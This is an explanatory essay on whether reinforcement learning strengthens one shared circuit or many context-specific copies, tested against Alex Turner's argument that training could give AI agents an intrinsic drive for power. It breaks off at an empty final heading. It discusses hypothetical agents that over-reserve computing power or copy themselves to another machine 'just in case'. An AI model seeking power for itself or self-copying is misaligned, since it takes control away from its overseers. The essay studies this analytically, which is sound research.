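# Whether Reinforcement Strengthens One Shared Representation or Many Context-Specific Copies

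## The question and the argument about learned values behind it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. The system acts, a person or a program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internals to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way for decades, and they now train language models this way too, including ones that write code or run long jobs on a computer with little supervision.

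An AI system trained by reinforcement often earns reward for the same kind of move in many different situations. Saving before spending, for example, earns reward in a trading game, a strategy game and a good deal of office work. After enough training, the system saves first in all of them. The training could have built one mechanism that every situation draws on, or a separate mechanism for each situation, with similar effects but no shared parts. An observer who sees only the system's behaviour in familiar situations could not tell which. In an unfamiliar situation, a system with one general mechanism may still save first, while a system with many separate mechanisms may not. The question therefore matters to anyone who wants to predict what values, if any, an AI system will learn from its training.

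### Networks, and what reward does to them

A neural network takes in numbers that describe the situation and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes them on. The last layer produces a probability for each action the system can take. Training changes only the weights.

In research on the internals of neural networks, a *feature* is a direction or pattern of activity that represents some property of the situation, such as the presence of a resource worth stockpiling. A *circuit* is a connected set of parts that carries out one step of the behaviour, such as detecting the resource and moving to collect it. The *readout* is the set of weights that turns a feature into a push towards or away from an action. Without a readout, the network detects the resource but does nothing about it. Two more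 terms describe the behaviour itself. A *context* is a recognisable type of situation in which the system acts and receives reward, and a *heuristic* is a tendency to act in a certain way, learned because acting that way led to reward in training.

Suppose an agent trains in three contexts. In a trading game, it does best if it builds up cash before trying any large deal. In a cloud-computing job processing a customer's data, it does better if it reserves machines and storage before starting. In a strategy game, it wins more often if it mines ore before raising an army. In all three contexts, the agent earns reward for following the heuristic "gather resources first".

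The simplest algorithm that could teach it this is the *policy gradient*. A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and the aim, as a lecture at Stanford (2026) puts it, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. After each action $a$ in a situation $s$, the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \cdot A(s,a) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

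Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. $A(s,a)$ is the *advantage*, the reward received minus the current policy's average reward (the tutorial *Getting the hang of policy gradients by reframing optimization as RL* gives the same definition for the simplest case). The last term, the gradient, lists how fast the log-probability of the chosen action rises as each weight increases. The update therefore makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse, in proportion to the difference.

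For example, suppose the agent chooses between gathering resources first and acting at once. The probability of gathering is $p = 1/(1+e^{-uf})$, where $f$ is the activity of a resource feature, equal to 1 when resources are at hand, and $u$ is its readout weight. At the start $u = 0$, so $p$ is 50%. Gathering earns a reward of 1 and acting at once earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5. If resources are at hand and the agent gathers, the advantage is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to $u$ is $(1-p)f = 0.5$. With an unrealistically large learning rate of 1, the weight rises by 0.25, which raises the probability of gathering next time to 56%.

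The update changes every weight that influenced the chosen action. Parts of the network that were inactive at the time get a gradient of zero and don't change. An active weight changes by the same rule whether the agent uses it only in the trading game or also in the cloud job and the strategy game. If the weight is shared, behaviour in those other contexts changes too. The formula has no term that rewards or penalises sharing.

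Saying that reward "strengthens the computation that produced the action" is mostly fine as shorthand. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher whose argument comes up below, once made a similar claim in general terms. In November 2022 he added a correction to *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), saying that policy gradients do not in general reinforce the computations that came before the reward. The calculation above contains a counterexample. The readout started at zero, so it contributed nothing to the first choice, which was pure luck, yet the update still increased it. A circuit that had made gathering less likely would also have been updated, in a way that weakened that effect. Turner's corrected wording is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. How broad a "kind of situation" is depends on how the network is wired internally.

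### Three designs for the same habit

There are at least three ways to build an agent that gathers first in all three contexts.

With *one shared feature*, the network has a single detector for useful resources and a single readout from that detector to gathering behavior. Cash, machines and ore all activate the same detector. This is the simplest case of a *shared representation*, meaning one feature or circuit used in many contexts.

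With *separate local circuits*, each context has its own detector and readout. The trading game has a pair for cash, the cloud job has one for spare machines, and the strategy game has one for ore. Each pair is a *context-specific copy*, which performs the same function as the others but is active in only one context.

With a *shared concept and local triggers*, the network has one resource detector, as in the shared design, but each context has a separate gate between the detector and the action. This gate is called a *trigger*, the part of a network that determines in which contexts a feature can affect action. Each trigger has its own readout behind it.

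The agent now enters a fourth context in which it has never trained, planning experiments for a research laboratory. It can reserve instruments and stock up on chemicals before the first experiment, or it can begin right away. The table shows the score each design assigns to gathering and the behavior we should then see. A higher score makes the action more likely, and $g_i$ is a trigger that equals 1 in context $i$ and 0 elsewhere.

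| Design | Score for gathering | First day in the laboratory | If someone deletes the resource feature that the trading game uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | $u f$ | The agent gathers first | The habit goes in all three trained contexts |
| Separate local circuits | $u_1 f_1 + u_2 f_2 + u_3 f_3$ | Training adds no push to gather | The habit goes in the trading game only |
| Shared concept, local triggers | $(g_1 u_1 + g_2 u_2 + g_3 u_3)\, f$ | The feature is active, but training adds no push to gather | The habit goes in all three; deleting one trigger would end it in one context |

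The earlier sum extends to this. Suppose the detectors already work, only the readouts change, and the agent gathers once in each of the three contexts. With a single readout the weight climbs from 0 to 0.25, then 0.44, then 0.59, and the agent now gathers with a probability of about 64% wherever the feature is active, the laboratory included. With three readouts each weight gets one push. The agent gathers 56% of the time in each trained context and still 50% in the laboratory. (That the shared weight collects three pushes while each local one collects a single push is also the root of the claim that shared parts learn faster.)

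On that first day, the designs with local circuits and with local triggers produce the same behavior. They differ internally, and probably also in how fast the agent learns in the laboratory once it is rewarded there, since an agent that already has the concept needs to learn only a new trigger and readout.

These cases are idealised, and two complications matter for any test. First, a local circuit may respond outside the context where it was learned. The detector for cash in the trading game could well respond to an auction, so a result from the fourth context is weak evidence unless that context is unlike the first three. Second, a shared feature affects behaviour only where it responds, so even a fully shared habit will not show up if the network does not represent a shelf of chemicals as a resource. Real networks may also mix the designs, with behaviour depending partly on a shared feature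 and partly on local circuits.

### Turner's argument, premise by premise

People who worry about power-hungry AI usually have *instrumental* power-seeking in mind: the agent pursues power because power helps with whatever else it is after. Turner, who signs his posts as TurnTrout, proposed in *Intrinsic Power-Seeking* (November 2024) that training might in addition produce an *intrinsic* taste for power, so that the agent pursues it for its own sake. His argument has six premises, here in paraphrase:

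1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks autonomously and reliably.
2. In doing so they will reinforce, and generalise, the behaviours that complete tasks reliably.
3. Many tasks involve seeking power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by seeking power.
5. Training will therefore reinforce the AI's power-seeking actions over and over.
6. There is a decent chance that the reinforced circuits put a priority on gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

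He concludes that there is a decent chance that the AI seeks power for itself when it can.

The premise that many tasks involve power-seeking has the largest literature behind it. "Power" has a broad meaning here. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts resources, information and better thinking as ways for an agent to increase its power to achieve its goals, so gathering resources before starting a task is a mild, everyday instance of power-seeking. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in environments with certain symmetries the best policies tend to seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes the underlying idea as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals and so will pursue it, but he doubts that such theorems support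 the alarming conclusions people draw from them. The argument from reinforcement needs only a modest version of the premise, in which resources help with enough of the tasks that people train AI systems on, and the agent discovers this early enough for reward to reinforce it. Both conditions seem likely to hold.

The argument has a gap between its fifth and sixth premises. The fifth is about actions that earn the agent reward, such as gathering cash, reserving machines and mining ore. The sixth is about "the reinforced circuits", a phrase which implies that the many tasks all strengthened the same circuits. But an agent trained on a thousand tasks might keep a separate local circuit for each, such as "in this trading game, hold cash until round ten". Reward would then have strengthened a thousand circuits, each through experience on only one task. The fifth premise would still be true, but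 nothing inside the agent would be about power in general.

So the argument needs a further premise that Turner does not list, which is that *reward strengthens largely the same circuits across different power-seeking tasks*. The word "generalise" in the second premise may hint at this, but it describes what shared circuits would produce without giving a reason to expect that result. The shared circuits must also include those that drive action, because a network could use the same concept of a resource in every context and still act to acquire resources only in some.

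Turner had seen the importance of this step two years earlier, when writing about reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues mainly that agents trained with reinforcement learning will probably not come to care about reward itself, but Turner allows for an exception in his answers to objections. If an agent trains on a broad range of tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, thoughts about reward might be reinforced on all of them, while anything specific to one task is reinforced only there. With "power" in place of "reward", this is the missing premise. Turner wrote only that such thinking "may" get reinforced, and added that training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. His argument also doesn't establish that the network has a common computation, only that every task will reinforce one if it exists.

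In a footnote to the same essay, Turner gives a reason to think that it will. He suspects that updates run most easily along concepts the network already has. Someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can learn, in one step, to run from large furry animals. Similarly, an agent that already has a general concept of resources would learn "gather resources" more readily than three unrelated routines. Turner supports this intuition with a passage from another of his essays, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which appeals to the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how small changes in the weights alter a network's behaviour. The kernel seems to adapt to the task during training, and the network then learns more quickly when new lessons resemble what it has already learned. This is a possible mechanism, but it leaves open whether hoarding cash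 and reserving machines count as similar for a given network. The reasoning also makes the outcome depend heavily on what the network knew before it received any reward. A language model already knows a great deal by then, since developers first train it to predict huge quantities of text. Turner says that he had not yet tried to analyse how this earlier training would affect the outcome.

Part of Turner's argument would hold even if the missing premise were false. If the trained tasks cover nearly everything the agent later does, a thousand local copies behave much like one general habit, and the agent over-collects resources almost everywhere. Turner's hypothetical examples include an agent that reserves a bit more computing power than it needs and one that bargains too hard for its user. He calls this a weak form of the problem, closer to a statistical bias than to a drive, and local copies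 could easily produce it. His stronger example is an agent that copies itself to another machine "just in case" something happens to the original. Few developers would knowingly reward anything like that, so for a habit learned in trading games and cloud jobs to extend that far, something inside the agent has to be general. What Turner fears most would be a *context-general value*, a tendency to pursue something in every context, including ones never trained. This version of the argument fails if the agent has only local copies.

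The argument has a second gap even if the circuits are fully shared. As Turner himself points out, an agent that gathers resources for its user and one that gathers them for itself take the same actions in training, so they earn the same reward. Sharing could explain why a preference for power becomes general, but not whether the agent seeks that power for itself or for its user.

### Shard theory, which fits both answers

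Turner calls the reinforced circuits "subshards", a term from *shard theory*, the account of learned values that he and Quintin Pope developed in 2022. Shard theorists hold that a trained agent has many *shards* rather than a single goal. Shards are influences on its decisions that past reward has built up and particular contexts activate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Berkeley centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives a human example. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led up to the moment ("tell a joke", "go and see her") grow stronger. This creates a friendship-shard, which influences the person's decisions when the friend is nearby.

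"When the friend is nearby" suggests a local circuit, and much of shard theory supports that reading. LessWrong's *shard theory* entry defines reinforcement as making a shard more likely to trigger again on *similar* inputs, which doesn't imply that it will trigger more on dissimilar ones. Udell's overview of the programme, *Shard Theory* (2022), starts with an infant who gets a lollipop onto his tongue more or less by accident. The sugar strengthens whatever computations were running just before, including one that responds to a bright red disc in the middle of the visual field. At that point the infant has a reflex for red discs, which is far from a general love of sweets.

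The same overview also describes how shards broaden. If crying happens to bring the lollipop within reach, reward strengthens both the crying and the grabbing, and the two link into a circuit that responds to more situations than either did alone. Because everyday tasks mix in many combinations, Udell expects the infant's values to broaden as it grows. This supports the idea of a shared representation, or at least a gradual move towards one.

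Udell does not commit to either answer about how shards are wired. Shards are parts of one large network, he writes, so they may "share feature detectors", but they may also be cut off from each other's information. To the extent that they share, the agent has a single representation of the world that every shard uses; otherwise, each shard has its own, which guides behaviour only once that shard is active.

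The part of that passage about sharing describes the *shared concept with local triggers*, in which many separate shards respond to a common set of features, each in its own context. This is a problem for Turner's argument about power, which depends on reward from many tasks accumulating in one place and producing a general drive. The theory from which he takes his vocabulary makes it equally natural to expect a general concept and a collection of local drives. The two could be reconciled if shards with similar effects merge over time. Perhaps they do, but that claim needs evidence.

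The theory could not settle the question in 2022 because it had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. Udell said that the experimental work was still to come and that the theory would probably not succeed, since most such attempts don't.

### Whether "intrinsic" adds anything

In a comment on Turner's post, gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer on AI, objected that he could see no difference between the "intrinsic" drive for power and the ordinary instrumental kind. Turner had predicted that agentic systems would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power outside their training situations in ways that did not look like part of a larger plan. gwern thought that both predictions were already true, and that both would be expected of any flexible agent in a messy world. On this view, an agent that keeps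 some savings or buys a little spare computing power without a definite use for it is being prudent, like a person who buys insurance, and an agent that never does so is bad at its job.

He also argued that even if some small circuits pursue power "for its own sake", the agent as a whole could still seek power only as a means to other ends. Every chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, at parts that simply act. A muscle contracts in response to a signal, without any reasoning, and the movement is still a means to an end. An agent whose power-seeking is entirely instrumental must also contain parts like this.

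Another commenter sent this last passage to Turner and paraphrased his answer. Turner said that gwern had it backwards. He said the subshards are pieces of an algorithm, not little agents with their own desires, and that the agent as a whole has the intrinsic desire. He granted that the word "prioritise" in his sixth premise might have misled people. He also said that the pieces just seek power, without following a wider plan that calls for it. The next commenter said they didn't understand this at all, and the discussion of it ended there.

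In the trained contexts, gwern is surely right. Where gathering resources is useful, an agent that works out each time that resources will help and an agent that gathers out of habit do the same thing, and it makes little difference which word one uses. Where gathering is not useful, the agent that reasons about means and ends should stop once it understands this, while the agent acting from habit would continue for a while. A later commenter in the thread came close to this point, remarking that an agent for which power had so often worked might reach for it too often.

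This matters for the three designs because the laboratory described so far cannot distinguish a shared habit from good reasoning. Instruments are useful there, so a capable planner would reserve them on the first day even if reward had never built a general habit of gathering. A fair test needs a second laboratory where stockpiling has a downside and no benefit, and where the agent can see this. If the agent stockpiles anyway the first time it is placed there, the tendency comes from its training, and the local circuits for cash, machines and ore are unlikely to be its source. Restraint would be harder to interpret, because it would be consistent with separate copies, closed triggers, or a shared habit that the agent's reasoning had overruled.

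## The case for one shared feature

Turner's argument works only if reward on many power-seeking tasks strengthens largely the same circuits. The best-developed reason to expect this is that shared parts learn faster because they are trained in every context. Once they produce the right behaviour, the context-specific parts have little left to learn. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) derives this for a simplified kind of network and describes training as a race between pathways. A separate argument is that weight decay, a standard part of training, penalises duplicate circuits.

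### A race small enough to solve by hand

Suppose the resource-gathering agent's network combines two of the designs. In each context, its score for gathering is a shared path's output plus the output of that context's own local path. To keep the algebra short, suppose also that the right score is 1 in every context and that training reduces the squared error by *gradient descent*, which changes every weight in small steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

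If each path were a single weight starting at zero, then with $N$ contexts the shared weight would grow $N$ times as fast as each local weight and end at $N/(N+1)$. With three contexts, the shared weight would end at 0.75 and each local weight at 0.25.

Extra layers make the race much more lopsided. Let each path be a product of two weights, one that builds the feature and one that reads it out. The gradient for either weight is proportional to the other, because a better feature does nothing for the score if nothing reads it, and a stronger readout does nothing if the feature is silent. Each path therefore grows in proportion to its current strength, like a debt at compound interest. Write $s$ for the output of the shared path, $l$ for the output of each local path and $e$ for the remaining error. If the two weights in a path start out equal, and the contexts come up equally often, then

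$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2N e\, s, \qquad \frac{dl}{dt} = 2 e\, l$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes both the time and the error:

$$\frac{l}{l_0} = \left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)^{1/N}$$

Here $s_0$ and $l_0$ are the starting strengths. With ten contexts, by the time the shared path has grown a hundredfold, each local path has grown by only 58%. Training ends when $s + l = 1$. The table gives the final strengths for two-weight paths that all start at 0.01.

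| Contexts trained | Shared path, one weight per path | Shared path, two weights per path | Each local path, two weights per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In a new context such as the research laboratory, the shared feature is active but no local path has been trained, so the push towards gathering comes entirely from the shared path. In the laboratory, an agent trained only in the trading game keeps half the push it had in the game, while an agent trained in ten contexts keeps 98%.

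Since $e$ cancels, the same relation holds on average for the policy gradient as for squared error, provided that the agent learns at the same pace in every context. In the earlier example, where gathering earns 1 and acting at once earns 0, the average push on the score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of gathering. This never reaches zero, so the score keeps creeping up. If training on the three contexts continues until the score is 4, the agent gathers 98% of the time in those contexts. The shared path supplies 3.93 of the 4, so the agent also gathers 98% of the time in the laboratory.

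### Why the local paths stop learning

The local paths stop growing because the error that drives their growth has gone, but nothing in this process removes them. Psychologists have known of a similar effect in animals, called *blocking*, since the 1960s. If a rat has learned that a noise comes before a shock, and the experimenter then adds a light to the noise, the rat learns little about the light. The noise already predicts the shock, so the rat has no surprise to learn from.

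The small race shows blocking clearly if the agent meets its contexts one after another. Say it masters the trading game first. With only one context involved, the shared path and the trading path tie at 0.50 each. The agent then starts on the cloud job, where the shared path already supplies 0.50 and the cloud job's own path supplies 0.01. Both grow by the same factor until they add up to 1, which leaves the shared path at 0.98 and the cloud path at 0.02. (The score in the trading game is now too high. If the agent goes back and forth between the two, the weights settle at the table's values for two contexts, 0.90 and 0.10.)

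In neural networks, the effect is called *gradient starvation*, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In that paper, the more frequent features in the training data slowed the learning of the less frequent ones. This is relevant here because a feature that is active in every context is more frequent than one that is active in a single context.

In the simplest example in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2020), a network with 500 hidden units learns to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points are shifted slightly so that horizontal position alone separates them almost perfectly, the network ignores vertical position, even though it is still informative. Neither longer training nor the usual remedies, including weight decay, made the network use vertical position again. Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified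 two-class problem with two features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

The speed argument only partly supports Turner's argument, because it gives a reason to expect a shared feature without showing what that feature will represent. Starvation favours whichever feature is common and quick to learn, which need not be the concept of a resource. In all three of the agent's contexts, gathering is useful at the *start* of the task, so a feature for "the task has just begun" would also be active in every context. The agent could learn that feature first, which would starve the resource feature. It would then have a shared habit of doing preparatory things early, which would carry over to new situations quite differently from a tendency to seek resources.

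### The same race in a network with many routes

Saxe and colleagues analysed *gated deep linear networks*. The layers of a linear network only multiply and add, so a stack of them can compute only what one layer could. Gates remove this limit by switching whole paths on or off for each input. The network can then treat inputs differently in different contexts, while each open path stays simple enough to describe with exact equations.

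Their main example is a routing task. The network receives the same few items through $M$ input domains, each with its own code for the items, and must describe them through $M$ output domains. The domains are like languages. Each pairing of an input domain with an output domain is a separate task, or route, so there are $M^2$ routes. Every input and output domain has its own weights, and a hidden layer connects the two sides. The underlying mapping from items to descriptions is the same on every route.

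The key step is to count pathways. The gradient for any set of weights is a sum over all the paths that run through it. With $M = 10$ and every route in training, the weights of one input domain lie on 10 routes, while a hidden layer that all routes use lies on 100. The designer could also give every route a private hidden layer, or let small groups of routes share one. Let $P$ be the number of routes that share a hidden layer, from 1 (a private one for each route) up to $M^2$ (one for all). The learning equations then reduce to

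$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2}\, w h E$$

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2}\, w^2 E$$

$w$ is the strength of the input and output weights, which start equal, and $h$ is the strength of the hidden weights. The unit of time depends on the learning rate. The remaining error is $E = S - w^2 h D$, where $S$ measures how strongly inputs and correct outputs go together in the data and $D$ measures how much the inputs vary. It is the same in both equations and shrinks to zero as the network learns. As in the two-weight race, each layer's growth depends on the strength of the others, so an early lead grows.

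$P$ appears only in the factors at the front. With $M = 10$, going from private hidden layers ($P = 1$) to a single common one ($P = 100$) raises the hidden layer's rate factor a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, and the outer layers' factor tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1. All of these wirings can solve the task perfectly, but some get there sooner. Saxe and colleagues conclude that if one network contains several of them, the one that shares most will dominate. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) states that one path in a two-path network wins completely when it reaches its final strength before the other has begun to learn. Uneven starting weights make this more likely, so a local circuit with a large enough head start could beat a shared one.

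In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues used seven input and seven output domains and trained each input domain with only four of the output domains, covering 28 of the 49 possible routes. The network also produced the right answer on the other 21, which is an example of *zero-shot transfer*, success in a context, or a combination of contexts, that the network never trained on. Each item produced the same activity in the first hidden layer whichever input domain it came through. The gates allowed this common code but did not force it, since different parts of the hidden layer could have served different routes. The network still learned the shared solution, starting from small random weights.

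### How much training it took to transfer

The shared path's advantage depends on how many routes use it. In simulations with ten input domains and ten output domains, Saxe and colleagues varied how many outputs they trained with each input. When they trained only a few, the network learned those routes but made large errors on the rest. The shared path began to dominate reliably when they trained about 40% of the routes.

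They then ran two tests on real images. The first used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each of 100 input domains scrambled the pixels in a different fixed way, and each of 100 output domains renamed the ten digits differently, making 10,000 tasks. The second used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 40 rotations of the images and 40 renamings of the classes, making 1,600 tasks. In both tests, accuracy on the trained routes was high throughout, and accuracy on the untrained routes caught up once about 40% of the routes were trained. The MNIST test is more impressive because different scramblings of the pixels don't resemble one another. In the CIFAR-10 test, neighbouring rotations differed by only 4.5 degrees, and the photographs first went through a frozen network that had already trained on all of CIFAR-10, so much of the shared representation was there from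 the start.

It would be a mistake to treat 40% as a constant of nature. When Saxe and colleagues ran MNIST tests of 1,600 tasks on a nonlinear network, whose neurons pass on positive signals in full but cut negative ones to a hundredth of their size, about 25% was enough. The threshold is also a fraction of all pairings, so in the large MNIST test it stood for roughly 4,000 tasks. (Other experiments put the necessary variety elsewhere, and a later section compares them.)

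More importantly, every input domain and every output domain in the untrained routes had taken part in training, and only the pairing was new. For the agent, this is like learning to recognise cash, machines and ore, learning to buy, reserve and mine, and then meeting a new combination of a familiar resource and a familiar action. The laboratory is a harder case if the agent does not yet represent chemicals as a resource. It would then resemble a network with a new input domain whose weights are still random, and the race would not help it. The 40% result supports the claim that a shared habit extends to new combinations of familiar parts, but a context-general value would also have to extend to unfamiliar inputs.

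### Small and large starting weights

All of the successes above used small starting weights, in what researchers call the *feature-learning regime* (or the "rich" regime), where a network's internal features change a great deal during training. Large starting weights put a wide network in the *lazy regime*, where the features hardly change and training mainly adjusts how the network uses them.

In the two-weight race, suppose that there are ten contexts and every path starts at 0.4 instead of 0.01. The shared path and a context's local path then supply 0.8 of the required 1 before training. Training raises the shared path to 0.58 and each local path to 0.42, so the shared path still supplies 0.18 of the missing 0.20. In a new context, though, the shared path provides only 0.58 of the full push, and 0.4 of that was there before training. The example also has a shared path built in, whereas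 a real network has to form one.

Large starting weights prevent the input domains from converging on a common code. Saxe and colleagues trained the routing network with a range of starting weight scales. Every version learned its trained routes perfectly, but only those with small starting weights transferred to untrained routes, and the image tests gave the same result. With large weights, each domain already turns the items into its own random and very rich pattern of activity. The later layers can learn to map these patterns to the correct outputs, so the error disappears before the input weights have changed much. The same item then still produces unrelated patterns in different domains, and untrained pairings fail.

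Turner's proposed mechanism also requires feature learning, because it relies on the neural tangent kernel adapting to the task, and the kernel stays fixed in the lazy regime.

It's not obvious which regime describes a language model during reinforcement learning, because after its earlier training on text its weights are neither small nor random. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) gives some reason to think that neither regime fits. It found that networks trained on one task and then another tend to reuse features from the first, and it described a further regime, "nested feature selection", in which the second round of training relies on a small subset of the existing features. If reinforcement learning works like this, the result depends mostly on whether the network already had a general resource feature. If it did, training can simply select that feature.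 The race from small weights would then describe how earlier training formed the feature better than what reward did to it.

### Copies cost more under weight decay

A second argument concerns which solution a network keeps, rather than which it reaches first. Many developers train with *weight decay*, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. If two networks do the same job, the one with smaller weights receives a smaller penalty.

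Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, showed what this implies for a network with several outputs. They consider *ReLU* neurons, a common type that passes on positive signals and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves its effect on the output unchanged. Weight decay therefore pushes the two sides towards equal length, where the penalty for the neuron is the length of its incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights. If a neuron with incoming weights of length 1 feeds $T$ outputs with a weight of 1 each, its outgoing weights have length $\sqrt{T}$, by Pythagoras, so its penalty is $\sqrt{T}$. Using a separate neuron for each output gives a penalty of 1 per neuron and $T$ in total. For three outputs, the penalty is about 1.7 with the shared neuron and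 3 with separate ones. For a hundred outputs, it is 10 with the shared neuron and 100 with separate ones.

Their outputs are different answers to the same input, whereas the agent takes the same action in response to different inputs. The arithmetic also favors sharing in the agent's case. If $N$ inputs drive one action and only one input is active in any context, a single neuron that reads them all incurs a penalty of $\sqrt{N}$, compared with $N$ for separate neurons.

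Shenouda and colleagues generated 50 data points with three outputs each from a network of five neurons, then trained networks of 150 neurons to fit them. With weight decay, five neurons were still active after training, and all three outputs used them. With no penalty, 130 were active, and with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, 85 were. However, weight decay pushes only weakly toward sharing, and the networks trained for two million steps on this tiny problem.

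The theorem guarantees that merging two neurons lowers the total loss only when their incoming weights are already close enough, which means the neurons already respond to nearly the same thing. Weight decay will therefore merge two copies of a resource detector. It gives much less reason to expect a network to merge a detector for bank balances with a detector for ore, unless earlier layers have already made the two look alike. Sharing under weight decay also doesn't prove that the tasks have a concept in common. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) found that training a network on several tasks at once can change its solution dramatically even if the tasks are not similar. A network might therefore use the same neuron for trading and mining because sharing it reduces the weight penalty.

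### When the network has to learn its own gates

The neural race model differs most from an ordinary network in its gates. Saxe and colleagues supplied the gates along with the data, so their network never had to work out which context it was in or which paths to open. How a trained agent works these out is a large part of the dispute, because the gates act as triggers.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, closed some of this gap. A ReLU neuron acts as its own gate because it switches off when its input is negative, and training determines when that happens. They trained a ReLU network to list an object's properties in a given context. Some properties held in every context and others in only one. They then looked for a gated linear network whose error followed the same curve throughout training, so that its gates would show how the ReLU network was organised.

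With three contexts, the matching network had four groups of neurons. One was active in all the contexts, and each of the other three was active in two of them. No neuron was specific to a single context, even though each context had a third of the context-dependent properties. With four and five contexts, there was again one common group, plus as many other groups as there were contexts, each inactive in just one context. Jarvis and colleagues also argued, partly by proof and partly by simulating the remaining candidates, that this is the fastest possible arrangement for a network with one hidden layer on this task. When the network had a second hidden layer, the first layer became common to all contexts. So networks still reuse neurons across contexts when they set their own gates, and this reuse increases with the number of contexts.

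The result is still not one shared feature with one readout. Each group also produces wrong outputs in some of the contexts where it is active, and the other groups learn to cancel the errors. The groups are shared, but correct behaviour depends on a balance between them that was learned for the trained contexts. That balance may not hold in a new context, so a network like this could share nearly all its neurons without having a general habit. Jarvis and colleagues point out that their method is informative only if a few groups are enough to describe the network, which may well not be true of a large one.

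*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (Sandbrink, 2024) describes a linear network that learns its gates and weights together by gradient descent. The gates adapt faster than the weights and stay within fixed bounds, and the tasks arrive in blocks. The weights instead formed modules that specialised in particular tasks or parts of tasks, and the gates learned to switch between the modules. These modules resemble local circuits, although the network could also combine them to handle new mixtures of tasks. Gradient descent alone evidently does not produce a preference for sharing, which also depends on how the gates learn and how the tasks arrive.

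### Other optimisers and larger steps

Whether the shared path wins also depends on the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. It wins because its lead compounds, and some optimisers prevent that. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) repeated the routing task with seven input and seven output domains, but trained each input with only two outputs, covering 14 of the 49 routes. Ordinary gradient descent on small batches of examples found the common structure and gave correct answers on all 49. Spectral GD, a simplified form of the Muon optimiser, rescales each update so that strong and weak patterns grow at the same speed. It also learned the 14 trained routes perfectly, but failed on the others.

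This is a serious limit because developers already use Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues list DeepSeek-V4, a large language model, among the systems trained with it. They also report that a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, did not extend what it had learned to related new data when trained with the full version of Muon, but did when trained with ordinary gradient descent. The comparison shows that whether reward strengthens the shared circuit fastest depends on the training method, so this can't be assumed for a model without knowing how it was trained. Because the networks are small, the comparison does not show that large models trained with Muon lack shared features.

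Step size matters too. The equations for the race assume extremely small steps. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied several parallel paths that can all do the same job. With small steps, one path takes over completely. With large steps, that solution becomes unstable, because the error is so sensitive to changes in the dominant path that each step overshoots, and the resulting oscillations move strength back to the other paths. (They describe the outcome as a shared representation, in the sense that several paths carry the signal, which is close to the opposite of the meaning here.)

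Their networks have no contexts, and their theorem requires paths with more than two layers, so it does not apply directly to competition between shared and local paths. The mechanism could still weaken the argument. A small change to a shared weight alters the score in all $N$ contexts, while a change to a local weight alters it in only one. The shared solution in the two-weight race is therefore more sensitive, and large steps would tend to move strength from the shared path to the local ones.

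### From correct answers to reward

All of these experiments use supervised training, in which the network receives the correct answer for every example. An agent trained on reward learns only about the actions it tries. If it almost never gathers resources in the cloud job, that job contributes almost nothing to the shared path. The effective $N$ is therefore the number of contexts in which the agent tries the behaviour and earns reward for it, which might be much smaller than the number of tasks it trains on.

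Transfer can make up for some of this. Suppose the trading game has brought the shared path to half its full strength before the agent has learned anything in the cloud job. The agent is then more likely to try reserving machines, and if that earns reward, the shared path gets stronger still. A habit that transfers in this way creates the experience that reinforces it. This cannot happen in supervised training, where the examples are the same whatever the network does.

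When an agent stockpiles in a task where storage is expensive, it earns less reward than expected, and the policy gradient weakens the shared path for every context that relies on it. Local paths can learn such exceptions separately, and a large network may have plenty of spare capacity for them. The routing network had no such exceptions. It had one correct mapping for every route, so all the updates to its hidden layer pointed in compatible directions. The shared path's speed advantage is therefore largest when the same behavior earns reward in every context, and the factor of $N$ shrinks as exceptions become more common.

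## The case for separate local circuits

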